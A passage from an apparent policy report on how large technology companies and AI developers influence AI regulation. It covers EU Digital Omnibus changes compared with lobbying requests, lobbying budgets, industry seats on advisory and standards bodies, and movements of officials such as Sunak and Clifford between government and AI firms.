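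The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited the three companies and five associations named in the comparison to reply, but it lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft. DigitalEurope, one of the associations, rejected the claims made in a second Corporate Europe Observatory report, but that report was about a different law.

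The comparison covers only the Commission's proposals, and legislators have since changed several of them. The table adds the later texts for five changes that affect AI. CCIA, DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and ITI are trade associations that represent large technology companies.

| Issue | Request | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | CCIA, DigitalEurope: wait at least 12 months after standards or guidance. Meta: pause the Act | Delay of up to 16 months | Law: fixed dates, 12 or 16 months later |
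| Registering systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | Dot Europe: no duty to register. DigitalEurope: abolish all registration | Duty removed | Law: duty kept, with less to report |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Google, ITI: allow for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allowed more widely | Law: allowed for all, under strict conditions |
| Personal data for training AI | CCIA, DigitalEurope: confirm that companies can rely on "legitimate interest" | Confirmed | Council position: confirmed |
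| Definition of personal data | DigitalEurope, Microsoft: narrow it | Narrowed | Council position: definition kept, new rules on coded data |

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote Google, Meta and Microsoft directly, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The comparison is therefore better evidence about large technology companies than about frontier developers as a group.

### The delay of high-risk duties

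The AI Act's high-risk duties cover stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The deadline for stand-alone systems has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Companies got a delay to fixed dates, but CCIA and DigitalEurope had wanted the start date to depend on when standards or other guidance became available. Under the adopted law, the duties start on the fixed dates even if the standards are late. Under DigitalEurope's formula, standards published in mid-2028 would have postponed the duties until at least mid-2029. The Commission had suggested a delay of up to 16 months, according to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*. In March 2026, MEPs voted 569 to 45 for a position that called for clear dates,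 according to an earlier European Parliament press release.

Meta asked the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the whole AI Act while it made "meaningful reforms", but the request failed. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, and most of the remaining provisions began to apply in August 2026.

Many others besides Meta and CCIA wanted a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves write that the Trump administration backed the campaign for a delay. EUobserver reported in November 2025 that France and Germany were pushing for simpler digital rules. Because the delay had so many powerful supporters, its resemblance to Meta's or CCIA's request is very weak evidence of who caused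 it.

The official explanation is also plausible. The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which is much the same reason the companies gave. Standards specify how to meet the Act's requirements, so enforcing the duties without them would have made compliance harder and more expensive.

But late standards do not fully explain the timing. At the end of October 2025, the Commission said it was not considering a pause in applying the AI rules (Euronews, 2025). The standards were already late then, yet three weeks later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. It may have distinguished between pausing the Act and delaying one part of it. It may also have given in to pressure from companies, national governments or Washington. Internal drafts and correspondence from those three weeks would be the best evidence of why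 it acted.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have amended two laws, the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety rules. The adopted regulation also amends the law on machinery. It removes AI in machinery from most of the AI Act and instructs the Commission to write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. This change mainly helps industrial companies, including European manufacturers. The January comparison could not include it, and any comparison of only the Commission's proposal with American companies' requests would leave it out.

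### Registration and data for correcting bias

Under the AI Act, a company can decide that a system used in a listed high-risk area, such as recruitment, poses no significant risk. The company must then register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed removing this duty, and an expert at the campaign group Access Now called the result "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act".

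The Parliament and the Council rejected the change. Their final text reduces the information companies must enter, but describes registration as "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. Companies must also document their reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it. Dot Europe therefore succeeded with the Commission but failed with the legislators. The Commission's proposal did not include DigitalEurope's request to abolish all registration.

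The January comparison identifies no manufacturer or government that had requested the removal. In this respect, the match is stronger evidence of industry influence on the Commission than the delay is. However, the Commission was trying to cut paperwork throughout the package and could have chosen this duty without prompting.

Companies got more of what they wanted in the rules on correcting bias. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct discrimination. Google asked the EU to extend this permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models, arguing that it would help developers build fairer models. The adopted law does this and also extends the permission to companies that use AI systems made by others.

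Under the extension, companies may use sensitive data only to find and correct serious bias, only if other data would not work, and only if they delete it afterwards. The comparison's heading, "Using your sensitive data to train AI", implies a broader permission. The proposed wording quoted in January allowed companies to use the data where "necessary", but the final law requires the use to be "strictly necessary", the standard in the original Act.

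The preamble also gives a reason that has little to do with developers' costs. It points out that a biased scoring tool for public permits can shut people out of services even if the law does not class it as high-risk. The two campaign groups reply that technical corrections often fail to remove bias and give companies an excuse to collect more data. If they are right, the change is poor policy, but that does not show who brought it about.

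### Personal data for AI training

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets companies use personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not override. AI developers already rely on this legal basis. CCIA complained that using it for AI training rested on a non-binding opinion from data protection authorities, and asked the Commission for legal certainty.

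The Commission proposed a new article confirming that developing and operating AI can count as a legitimate interest. Its draft would also let developers leave sensitive data in a training set if removing it would take disproportionate effort, provided they kept it out of the system's output. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl call this subject a top priority for the industry and say almost every company and association lobbied on it.

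Germany wanted something similar. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) recounts that in September 2025 the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, praised OpenAI's Sam Altman at an award ceremony and promised to give AI "the training data it needs". The German government also put forward an influential paper on simplifying the GDPR. Technology companies may have persuaded the German government, which may in turn have persuaded the Commission. Lobbying is as hard to separate from government preference here as it was when Mistral and Aleph Alpha opposed the original AI Act.

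The Council's first compromise, under Cyprus's presidency, dropped several of the Commission's proposed changes to privacy law, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, considered the AI provisions still unresolved. In March, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries emailed a Danish official to say he had heard that the Council was withdrawing some of the proposals, and asked to discuss it. Duffy published the email in October. It shows that Meta was following the negotiations closely and was worried about losing parts of the Commission's text, but not that the official did anything as a result.

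Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and by October the Council had approved a version of the AI training article. Google held a reception in Brussels around 30 September to mark the Irish presidency (The Brussels Times, *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks*, 7 October 2026). The reception is evidence of access. But many American AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the country's economic interest in attracting them could explain its position without any lobbying over the text.

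Privacy advocates and journalists disagree about how much the Council's article would allow. The privacy group noyb (2026) argues companies could use nearly any personal data for AI because their interests would prevail by default. Rudl describes a narrower rule that keeps the GDPR's existing legal basis and people's right to object. The difference affects scoring because CCIA asked for confirmation of an existing legal ground, and on noyb's reading the Council has offered considerably more.

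Germany voted against the Council's final position, although both noyb and Duffy write that the Council's deregulation had German support. Germany probably supported the AI article and opposed the package for other reasons, so its vote is a poor guide to its view on training data. Government sources told Rudl that Germany had wanted an impact assessment first, and it also objected to a rule on how often websites may ask users about cookies.

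Companies have not got everything they wanted from the data bill. The Commission had proposed that coded data, in which a number replaces a name, should fall outside the GDPR for any company that could not identify the person. The Council kept the existing definition of personal data but added rules on coding that are meant to make AI training easier. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a June post on the blog Truth on the Market, argued that the Council's draft left too much to the regulators whose strict readings of the law had made reform necessary.

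The Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment, as Turki noted in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on the package from the news site netzpolitik.org. The European Ombudsman has criticised similar haste in other proposals. A full assessment would have given researchers an official account of the options the Commission considered and who stood to benefit.

The later negotiations are better documented. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026) contains written comments from 14 governments, including Germany and France, dated June 2026. Researchers could compare these comments with companies' earlier papers to see which governments adopted the companies' wording. Ireland is not among the 14, so researchers would need other documents to learn its reasons for the October text.

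### Spending and meetings

The technology industry spends €151 million or €73 million a year on EU lobbying, depending on which organisations are counted. Both figures come from studies that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl worked on, using the EU Transparency Register.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | The whole digital industry | Technology companies and associations declaring at least €1 million |
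| Yearly total | €151 million | €73 million |
| Earlier figure | €113 million in 2023 | Not comparable |

*Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) explains that the 2026 study covered only 173 large spenders from all sectors, out of 17,501 organisations in the register, so the lower figure does not mean that spending halved. If both studies defined the technology sector the same way, about half of the sector's declared spending comes from organisations with budgets below €1 million.

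The €151 million is a cautious estimate because the two groups used the bottom of each declared spending band, except the lowest, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. This method can distort changes over time, because a small increase that moves a company into a higher band is counted as a jump from the bottom of one band to the bottom of the other. Some of the 34 percent rise since 2023 may also come from organisations that have joined the register since then. LobbyControl's *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026) avoids the problem of new registrants by following the same large spenders, in all sectors, for a year. Their declared budgets rose by 7.8 percent, so at least some of the growth in corporate lobbying is real.

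Euronews reported that the ten largest technology spenders declared €49 million in lobbying spending in 2025, up from €40 million two years earlier. They account for about €9 million of the industry's €38 million increase, so most of the growth came from smaller spenders. The top ten includes Europe's Telefónica and the association DigitalEurope, so the total does not cover only American companies. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* gives a figure of more than €35 million for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

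These totals cover lobbying on every digital law, not just the omnibus. The register's data are also unreliable in places. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) found at least 12 implausibly high entries among 175 organisations that declared €1 million or more.

Large technology companies held an average of three lobbying meetings a day in the first half of 2025, and AI was the most common subject, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Amazon had the most meetings with Commission officials, and Meta had the most with MEPs. These meetings could have influenced the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals, which it published later.

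The January comparison also counts 38 meetings between Meta and far-right MEPs since the 2024 election, compared with one in the entire previous term. Better records probably explain part of this increase, since most MEPs did not have to publish their meetings then. Meta met four far-right MEPs in one week of December 2025, mostly to discuss the omnibus. Those meetings came too late to influence the Commission's text, but they could have affected the Parliament's amendments.

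All of these counts come from campaign groups, and the two that produced most of them want the EU to reject the omnibus. But the register and meeting logs they used are public, so other researchers can repeat the counts.

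## Industry seats on advisory and standards bodies

A company has to request a meeting to lobby a minister, but one with a seat on an advisory body is regularly invited to meetings, sees papers early and may help to write the advice. Governments usually publish the members' names, so outsiders can work out which organisations were represented and in what proportion. Some also publish members' declared interests. But membership lists do not show who drafted the advice or who gave way in an argument.

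### Who sits on AI advisory bodies

The table sorts the members of three bodies by their main job at the time of appointment. It counts Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia as other companies. The EU figures are approximate because several members had more than one role.

| Body | Frontier developers | Other companies and trade associations | Universities, institutes and think tanks | Civil society and unions | Public officials | Total |
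|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018 | 1 | about 23 | about 18 | about 7 | about 3 | 52 |
| US Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 22 |
| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, first appointments, 2026 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Nearly half of the EU group's members came from business, but Google was the only frontier developer among them. OpenAI was still small in 2018, and Anthropic did not exist. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight and transparency. The Commission based its 2020 plans for regulation on these requirements, and the AI Act's preamble cites them, so the EU adopted much of the group's advice.

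The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, complained in 2019 that industry pressure had weakened that advice. He and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando had drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but these appeared in the final guidelines as "critical concerns". This is one participant's account, but if it is accurate, a company employee helped write the stricter version, which the membership list alone would not show. The AI Act later banned one of these uses, the scoring of citizens' social behaviour.

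Companies held 13 of the 22 seats on the Homeland Security board, mostly through their chief executives. Meta had none because the department excluded social media companies. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, for using AI safely in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Two months later the Trump administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, so the companies' excellent access lasted less than a year and led to no binding policy.

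Business has a much larger share of seats on the president's science council. President Trump named the first 13 members in March 2026, and 12 of them were company founders, executives or investors, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Sorting members by their main job leaves out some ties. Marc Andreessen, counted here as an investor, has long sat on Meta's board and helps fund the super PAC network Leading the Future.

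Zuckerberg and Huang reportedly shaped the White House accord that September through private contacts, not through the council. Access they already had could explain both their council seats and their part in the accord.

The nearest British equivalent was the AI Council, whose members came from companies, universities and public bodies. It advised the government from 2019 to 2023 and called for a national AI strategy in its January 2021 roadmap. The government published one that September. Ministers had created the council to advise on such plans, so the timing is weak evidence that its members changed anyone's mind. Britain has since relied more on individual advisers, such as Matt Clifford, and on specialised groups. The AI Energy Council, set up in 2025, brings Google, Microsoft and Amazon together with energy companies, the energy regulator and the grid operator.

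### The US law on balanced committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to obtain collective advice, if they include people from outside the federal government. Each committee must have a charter, announce its meetings, open most of them to the public, and keep minutes. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented".

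The Act requires a balance of points of view, so it sets no quota for companies. An agency could argue that a committee made up only of technology executives is balanced because they disagree, as Anthropic and Google did over export controls. Federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the requirement, since the Act does not define balance. In 2020, however, a judge ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement.

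US agencies can avoid the Federal Advisory Committee Act in several ways, many of them legitimate. The Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt advisory committees if the secretary publishes each committee's purpose and membership. The department set up its AI board under this provision. In any agency, a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee can usually meet in private, even if it does most of the drafting. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover groups made up only of permanent federal employees, who can then consult companies separately, or meetings at which outsiders give individual opinions and make no joint recommendation.

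An agency can also appoint an individual adviser as a special government employee, a temporary official who may work up to 130 days a year and often keeps an outside job. Because a single adviser is not a committee, the agency does not have to balance the appointment with another. Public Citizen's *Isn't That Special?* warns that the Trump administration's use of these posts creates conflicts of interest well beyond the best-known case, Elon Musk. Special government employees must still follow federal conflict-of-interest rules. Those rules mostly do not apply to committee members who represent an industry, because the government expects them to argue for it.

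### The EU's envoy for industrial AI

The European Commission's rules on balance in its expert groups do not cover individual advisers. On 3 June 2026, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. Haeck (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* that he advises the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on increasing the use of AI in industry.

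Siemens builds AI into industrial products and is not a frontier developer. It lobbied the EU to remove such products from the AI Act, and the Digital Omnibus did this for machinery. Snabe could not have caused this as envoy, because legislators had agreed the omnibus before his contract began on 16 June. The objection to his appointment is about what he might do in the role.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory, Transparency International EU, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby asked the European Commission on 10 June to revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy. Their letter, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (The Good Lobby, 2026), lists the envoy's ties to five organisations.

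| Organisation | Snabe's position | The groups' concern |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Chair of the supervisory board | Large stake in AI; spends at least €3.5 million a year on EU lobbying |
| Google Cloud | Advisory board, suspended | Recent role may still influence him |
| C3.ai, an American AI software company | Advisory board, suspended | Still owns shares worth over $4 million |
| Bloom Energy | Board member and investor | Supplies power equipment for data centres, which are part of the envoy's brief |
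| Temasek, Singapore's state investment company | Board member | Holds stakes in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba |

The letter relies on two rules. Commission members must ensure that a special adviser's duties do not conflict with any outside activities, and the EU's Staff Regulations bar advisers from handling matters in which they have a personal interest, including a financial one, that could impair their independence. Forty-one centre-left MEPs had raised similar concerns the day before (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*).

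In reply to the criticism in the press, the Commission said that Snabe would suspend his participation in several boards until his term ended in March 2027, and that further safeguards would apply if he then returned to industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). Its spokespeople also argued that the Commission lacked his expertise and that the role concerned the use of AI in industry, not legislation, according to Padovanews' *Hagemann Snabe’s Influence on EU Policy*.

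Both arguments have some force. The European Commission's list (2026) names two other special advisers whose work includes AI, the law professor Anu Bradford and the former Hungarian health official Miklós Szócska. Neither has run an industrial company. But the distinction between using AI and regulating it is only partly reassuring, because Siemens could gain from advice about which factory systems Europe should adopt, and Bloom Energy from advice about data centres, even if the law did not change.

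The checks before an appointment depend heavily on what candidates disclose. According to an earlier decision by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the candidate declares that there is no conflict and lists outside activities, and the commissioner or the head of their office signs a statement of assurance. The personnel department then checks these papers, may ask for more, and reports to the full Commission, which decides. In another case, the Ombudsman found that the department had checked an adviser's new job at an energy company only in August 2020, three months after she reported it and a month after her official appointment. The department had learned of the risk through a request for documents.

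In Snabe's case, the Commission had not answered the four groups' letter by 10 September, when the Ombudsman opened an inquiry (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) described the initial step as a request that the Commission reply. By 12 November the matter had become more serious. The inquiry, which is not a finding that anyone broke the rules, concerns whether the Commission followed its own conflict-of-interest rules. The case page also lists a possible failure to be open about decisions (European Ombudsman, 2026, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations and its Rules*).

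The known safeguards deal with only part of the problem. Suspending a board seat should stop Snabe from working for that company during his term, but he keeps his shares and can take the seat back afterwards. A stricter rule banning outside jobs would exclude nearly every serving executive, because special advisers work only about 25 days a year on average. The Commission would have to recruit retired executives or academics, whose knowledge of industry may be less current.

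### The committees that write AI standards

Companies can also influence what the AI Act requires in practice by helping to write the technical standards for high-risk AI systems, which cover duties such as managing risks and using suitable data. Authorities assume that a company following an approved standard complies with the matching part of the law (a "presumption of conformity"). The Code of Practice has a similar role for general-purpose models.

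Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, develop the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. By its earlier count, 55 percent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. But the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

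The two counts may differ less than they seem to, because a self-employed consultant could be classed as independent in one and as a business representative in the other. The committee's own list doesn't resolve this because it omits members' employers, and the online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The complainants wanted consultants to name their clients, which would help more than another count.

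Seat counts also don't measure how much work each participant does. Four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, take part with EU funding. The small-business body chairs the working group on risk and quality management standards, and the consumer body has experts in every group. The environmental body mostly monitors. Together the four receive about €4.2 million a year for standards work in all fields, not much more than Siemens spends on EU lobbying.

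A smaller group has since taken on some of the drafting. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to ask the committee for a small team of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. This was a sensible response to the delay, but it favours organisations that can pay someone to attend regularly, so the drafting team could be unbalanced even if the committee is balanced.

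The Commission has some control over the final standards. Seven of its officials observe the committee without voting or drafting, and a standard has no legal effect until the Commission approves it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the requirements. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard on AI management because it treated risk differently from the Act. Companies on the committee therefore cannot simply write their own rules, although officials who see a finished draft may not know which options the experts discarded or at whose request.

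The committee's minutes would help inform outsiders, but only participants receive them. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons for this restriction. The committee's code of conduct also asks participants not to reveal who said what without consent. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the EU's top court had required public access to approved standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants.

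The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration, finding that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve more civil society groups. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised her request for more openness. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which says it can't require the standards bodies to change a draft's technical content if the draft meets the legal requirements. It is still unclear whether the Commission will press the standards bodies to publish members' employers, which would not affect the technical content.

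## Staff moves between governments and AI developers

Two people who drafted national AI strategies now work for frontier developers. Matt Clifford, who wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, joined Anthropic in September 2026. Dean Ball, who helped draft the US AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, joined OpenAI a few months earlier. Both moved about a year or more after their plans came out, so the moves alone don't show that either man had a future employer in mind while working on his plan.

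This movement, known as the revolving door, also runs from companies into government, and some people hold public and private roles at the same time. A job move could affect policy in at least four ways, each of which would leave a different pattern in the records.

| What the person brings | How it could affect policy | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | They know how models or governments work | They stay valuable after their old colleagues leave office |
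| Contacts | Former colleagues take their calls | Their value falls when those colleagues leave office |
| Shared outlook | They see problems as the industry does | They agree with the industry even where their old employer gains nothing |
| Hope of a future job | They avoid upsetting likely employers | They are lenient before leaving office, mainly towards companies that might hire them |

Wei and colleagues class the revolving door as an incentive and treat shared outlook separately, as a form of "cultural capture". Common backgrounds and friendships can produce a shared outlook, so an official can have one without changing jobs. Expertise may even work against the industry, because a former developer employee who now tests models for a government knows where companies' own tests are weak.

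### What research on other industries has found

The best-known evidence on the value of contacts comes from Washington lobbying firms. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) studied former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. When the politician they worked for leaves Congress, these lobbyists keep their knowledge and ability but lose a contact in office, so a sudden fall in their revenue is a good measure of what the contact was worth.

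"Revolving Door Lobbyists" used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 and career records to compare lobbyists whose former bosses left Congress with lobbyists whose former bosses, from the same party and chamber, stayed. When a senator left, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by an average of 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year at the median. The drop came within six months and lasted. Lobbyists whose former bosses had not sat on any of the most powerful committees had no measurable loss.

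The $182,000 is lost contract revenue, not lost pay. The researchers credited the full value of each contract to every lobbyist named on it, so a $40,000 contract with four lobbyists counted as $40,000 for each. The lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which could reflect expertise or contacts the data didn't include.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues show that clients pay for connections, but not that the connections changed any law. They left out in-house lobbyists because companies' own reports contain no revenue figure per lobbyist. Frontier developers have hired many former officials directly, so the 24 percent figure is only a rough guide to what those officials are worth to the developers.

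Former officials may also help companies win public money. Eliet-Doillet (2025), in *From D.C. to VC*, studied officials who joined venture capital firms, using the 2019 US government shutdown as a shock to the supply of such recruits. Start-ups in which a former official served as lead partner or as a director appointed by the venture firm secured nearly $1 million in government awards. The former officials' knowledge of how to apply could explain this as well as their government contacts could.

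Evidence is mixed on whether officials favor companies that might later hire them. A 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, which Wei and colleagues cite, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later moved to the private sector had generally enforced the law more aggressively, probably to demonstrate their skill. The prospect of a job with an AI developer could likewise make officials stricter or more lenient, depending on what developers reward. Developers may prefer demanding officials when hiring people to test models, but friendly ones when hiring lobbyists.

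### Documented AI cases

The table lists seven people whose moves or overlapping interests involve AI companies.

| Person | Government role | Industry role | Stated defence or relevant safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister, 2022–24 | Senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, 2025 | Internal advice only; pay goes to charity |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Sunak's chief of staff | External affairs, Anthropic | No lobbying of the UK government |
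| George Osborne | UK chancellor, 2010–16 | Head of OpenAI for Countries, from 2026 | Helping countries share AI's benefits |
| Matt Clifford | UK AI adviser and research agency chair | Technology investor; Anthropic, from 2026 | Declared interests; stepped aside from Anthropic matters |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Head of the US AI Safety Institute, 2024–25 | Anthropic, from 2025 | Works on socially useful applications |
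| David Sacks | White House AI adviser, from 2025 | Venture capital investor | Sold some holdings; waivers for others |
| Aura Salla | MEP, from 2024 | Head of Meta's EU lobbying until 2023 | Left Meta before entering the European Parliament |

The fullest records concern Sunak, because Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) had to advise on both of his jobs. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic post found that he had made no decisions specific to the company and had met it once in a small group, at a roundtable in May 2023. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he did in office.

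The committee worried more about unfair access. For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, advise the company on government contracts or initiate contact with officials on its behalf. He told the committee that the company wanted his background in finance and technology and his understanding of world affairs. Anthropic promised in writing to keep him away from lobbying.

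The two years began in July 2024, so these conditions expired in July 2026, only nine months after ACOBA published its advice. Sunak must still protect confidential government information, and a separate parliamentary rule bans him from paid lobbying while he is an MP.

Microsoft had more at stake in Britain than Anthropic did. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's Microsoft post describes a purchasing agreement between the company and the government worth about £9 billion over five years. The Cabinet Office thought it unlikely that Sunak had been directly involved in departments' decisions on Microsoft contracts. His government had also passed a competition law that could hurt the company, which counts against the idea that he used his office to please a future employer. Microsoft, like Anthropic, said he would not lobby the government.

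Sunak's contacts among ministers were probably less useful by then, since his party had lost power. If his case resembles those of the American lobbyists, the companies were paying mainly for something else, such as his judgement, prestige or acquaintance with foreign leaders. But he also knew civil servants, who stay when governments change.

In its conditions for Booth-Smith, ACOBA advised that he should have no direct engagement with the British government on Anthropic's behalf, but added that contact initiated by the government would not break the rules. A minister could therefore invite him to a meeting, and outsiders reading the meeting log could not tell who had suggested it.

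Osborne took his job at OpenAI more than nine years after leaving office, long after any British restrictions on him as a former minister had ended. Reuters reported that he works with governments on national AI strategies. In UKTN (2025), he praised OpenAI's leaders for caring "very deeply" about developing AI responsibly. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, attributed the appointment to a shared belief that AI was becoming critical infrastructure, the business group AGCC reported. Many of Osborne's meetings will be with foreign governments, so British transparency returns won't include them.

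In the United States, Elizabeth Kelly led the AI Safety Institute when it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and she joined Anthropic the next year. The institute announced both agreements on the same day, so the Anthropic agreement is weak evidence that she favoured a future employer. A difference in how the institute tested the two companies' models would be stronger evidence.

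A search for people who went straight from government to an AI developer would miss those who held another job in between. Anthropic's global affairs chief, Tino Cuéllar, served on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and on California's Supreme Court, but he joined the company from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank where he was president.

Former regulators can also represent developers through other organisations. Rich Glick once chaired the federal commission that regulates electricity markets. Tanglis and O'Grady report that his consulting firm now represents the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, in discussions at the largest regional grid operator. Lobbying reports do not cover that work.

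### Two roles at once

Clifford advised the British government on AI while he co-owned Entrepreneur First, an investment firm. Democracy for Sale used freedom of information law to obtain a list of the firm's holdings, which showed stakes in 449 technology companies. Clifford held dozens more investments in his own name.

The government defended the arrangement in January 2025, when a minister stressed in a written answer to Parliament that Clifford's post was unpaid and that he had declared his interests and agreed safeguards with the technology department (Clark, 2025, *Matt Clifford*). The department published a declaration naming Entrepreneur First but not the companies that firm had invested in. The department considered that information commercially sensitive, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*.

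Clifford also sold his shares in the AI company Faculty. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) recorded the sale in an update on 24 February 2025, six weeks after the government published his plan.

Recusal, or stepping aside from decisions, works poorly for a conflict this broad. An adviser can leave the room when officials discuss a grant to one company, but a plan to expand AI across the economy could help hundreds of companies in an investor's portfolio at once. The full list of holdings would have let outsiders check whether any recommendation helped a few of those companies much more than their competitors. The number of holdings is a sign of how broad the conflict was, but it doesn't show that the conflict changed the plan.

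Clifford left the adviser post in July 2025 to spend more time with his family, according to UKTN's *Matt Clifford to step back as Prime Minister’s AI advisor* (2025). He remained chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money, and planned to stay on as chair when he joined Anthropic a year later. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told MPs that officials learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July 2026 and agreed safeguards in August.

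Anthropic said Clifford would recuse himself from matters involving the company, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and on spending within programmes. Figueiredo (2026) reported this in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* on 2 September, the day Anthropic announced the appointment. According to The Stack, Clifford said that people everywhere wanted a say in how AI was built and used, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

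Two days later, Chi Onwurah wrote in a House of Commons letter that the two roles created "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford decided on 6 September to give up the ARIA post, saying he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work. Stan (2026) notes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that The Guardian described Clifford as forced out by pressure from MPs, while he presented the decision as his own.

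openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) objected mainly to what he could learn at ARIA. The chair sees confidential information about British companies, and Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups that year by openDemocracy's count. Recusal keeps someone out of a decision but can't make them forget what they know. The government did tell Clifford not to use ARIA's information to help Anthropic, a rule that outsiders can hardly check.

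openDemocracy reported that he would stay as interim chair for six months, but McDonald's letter set an end date of 6 November. In the meantime, ARIA could agree no partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the business department every two weeks on its use of the safeguards. These reports would be the best evidence of how often the two jobs collided. ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law, but the department that received the reports is not.

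In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee also asked the government to publish its assessments and advice so that MPs could see how officials had approved the original arrangement. McDonald's letter lists the later safeguards in full but only summarises the August ones.

### Conflict-of-interest waivers

US law deals with overlapping interests more formally. It is a crime for federal officials to work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, unless they first obtain a waiver. Their superiors can grant one only if they find the interest too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Officials can also sell the asset or recuse themselves.

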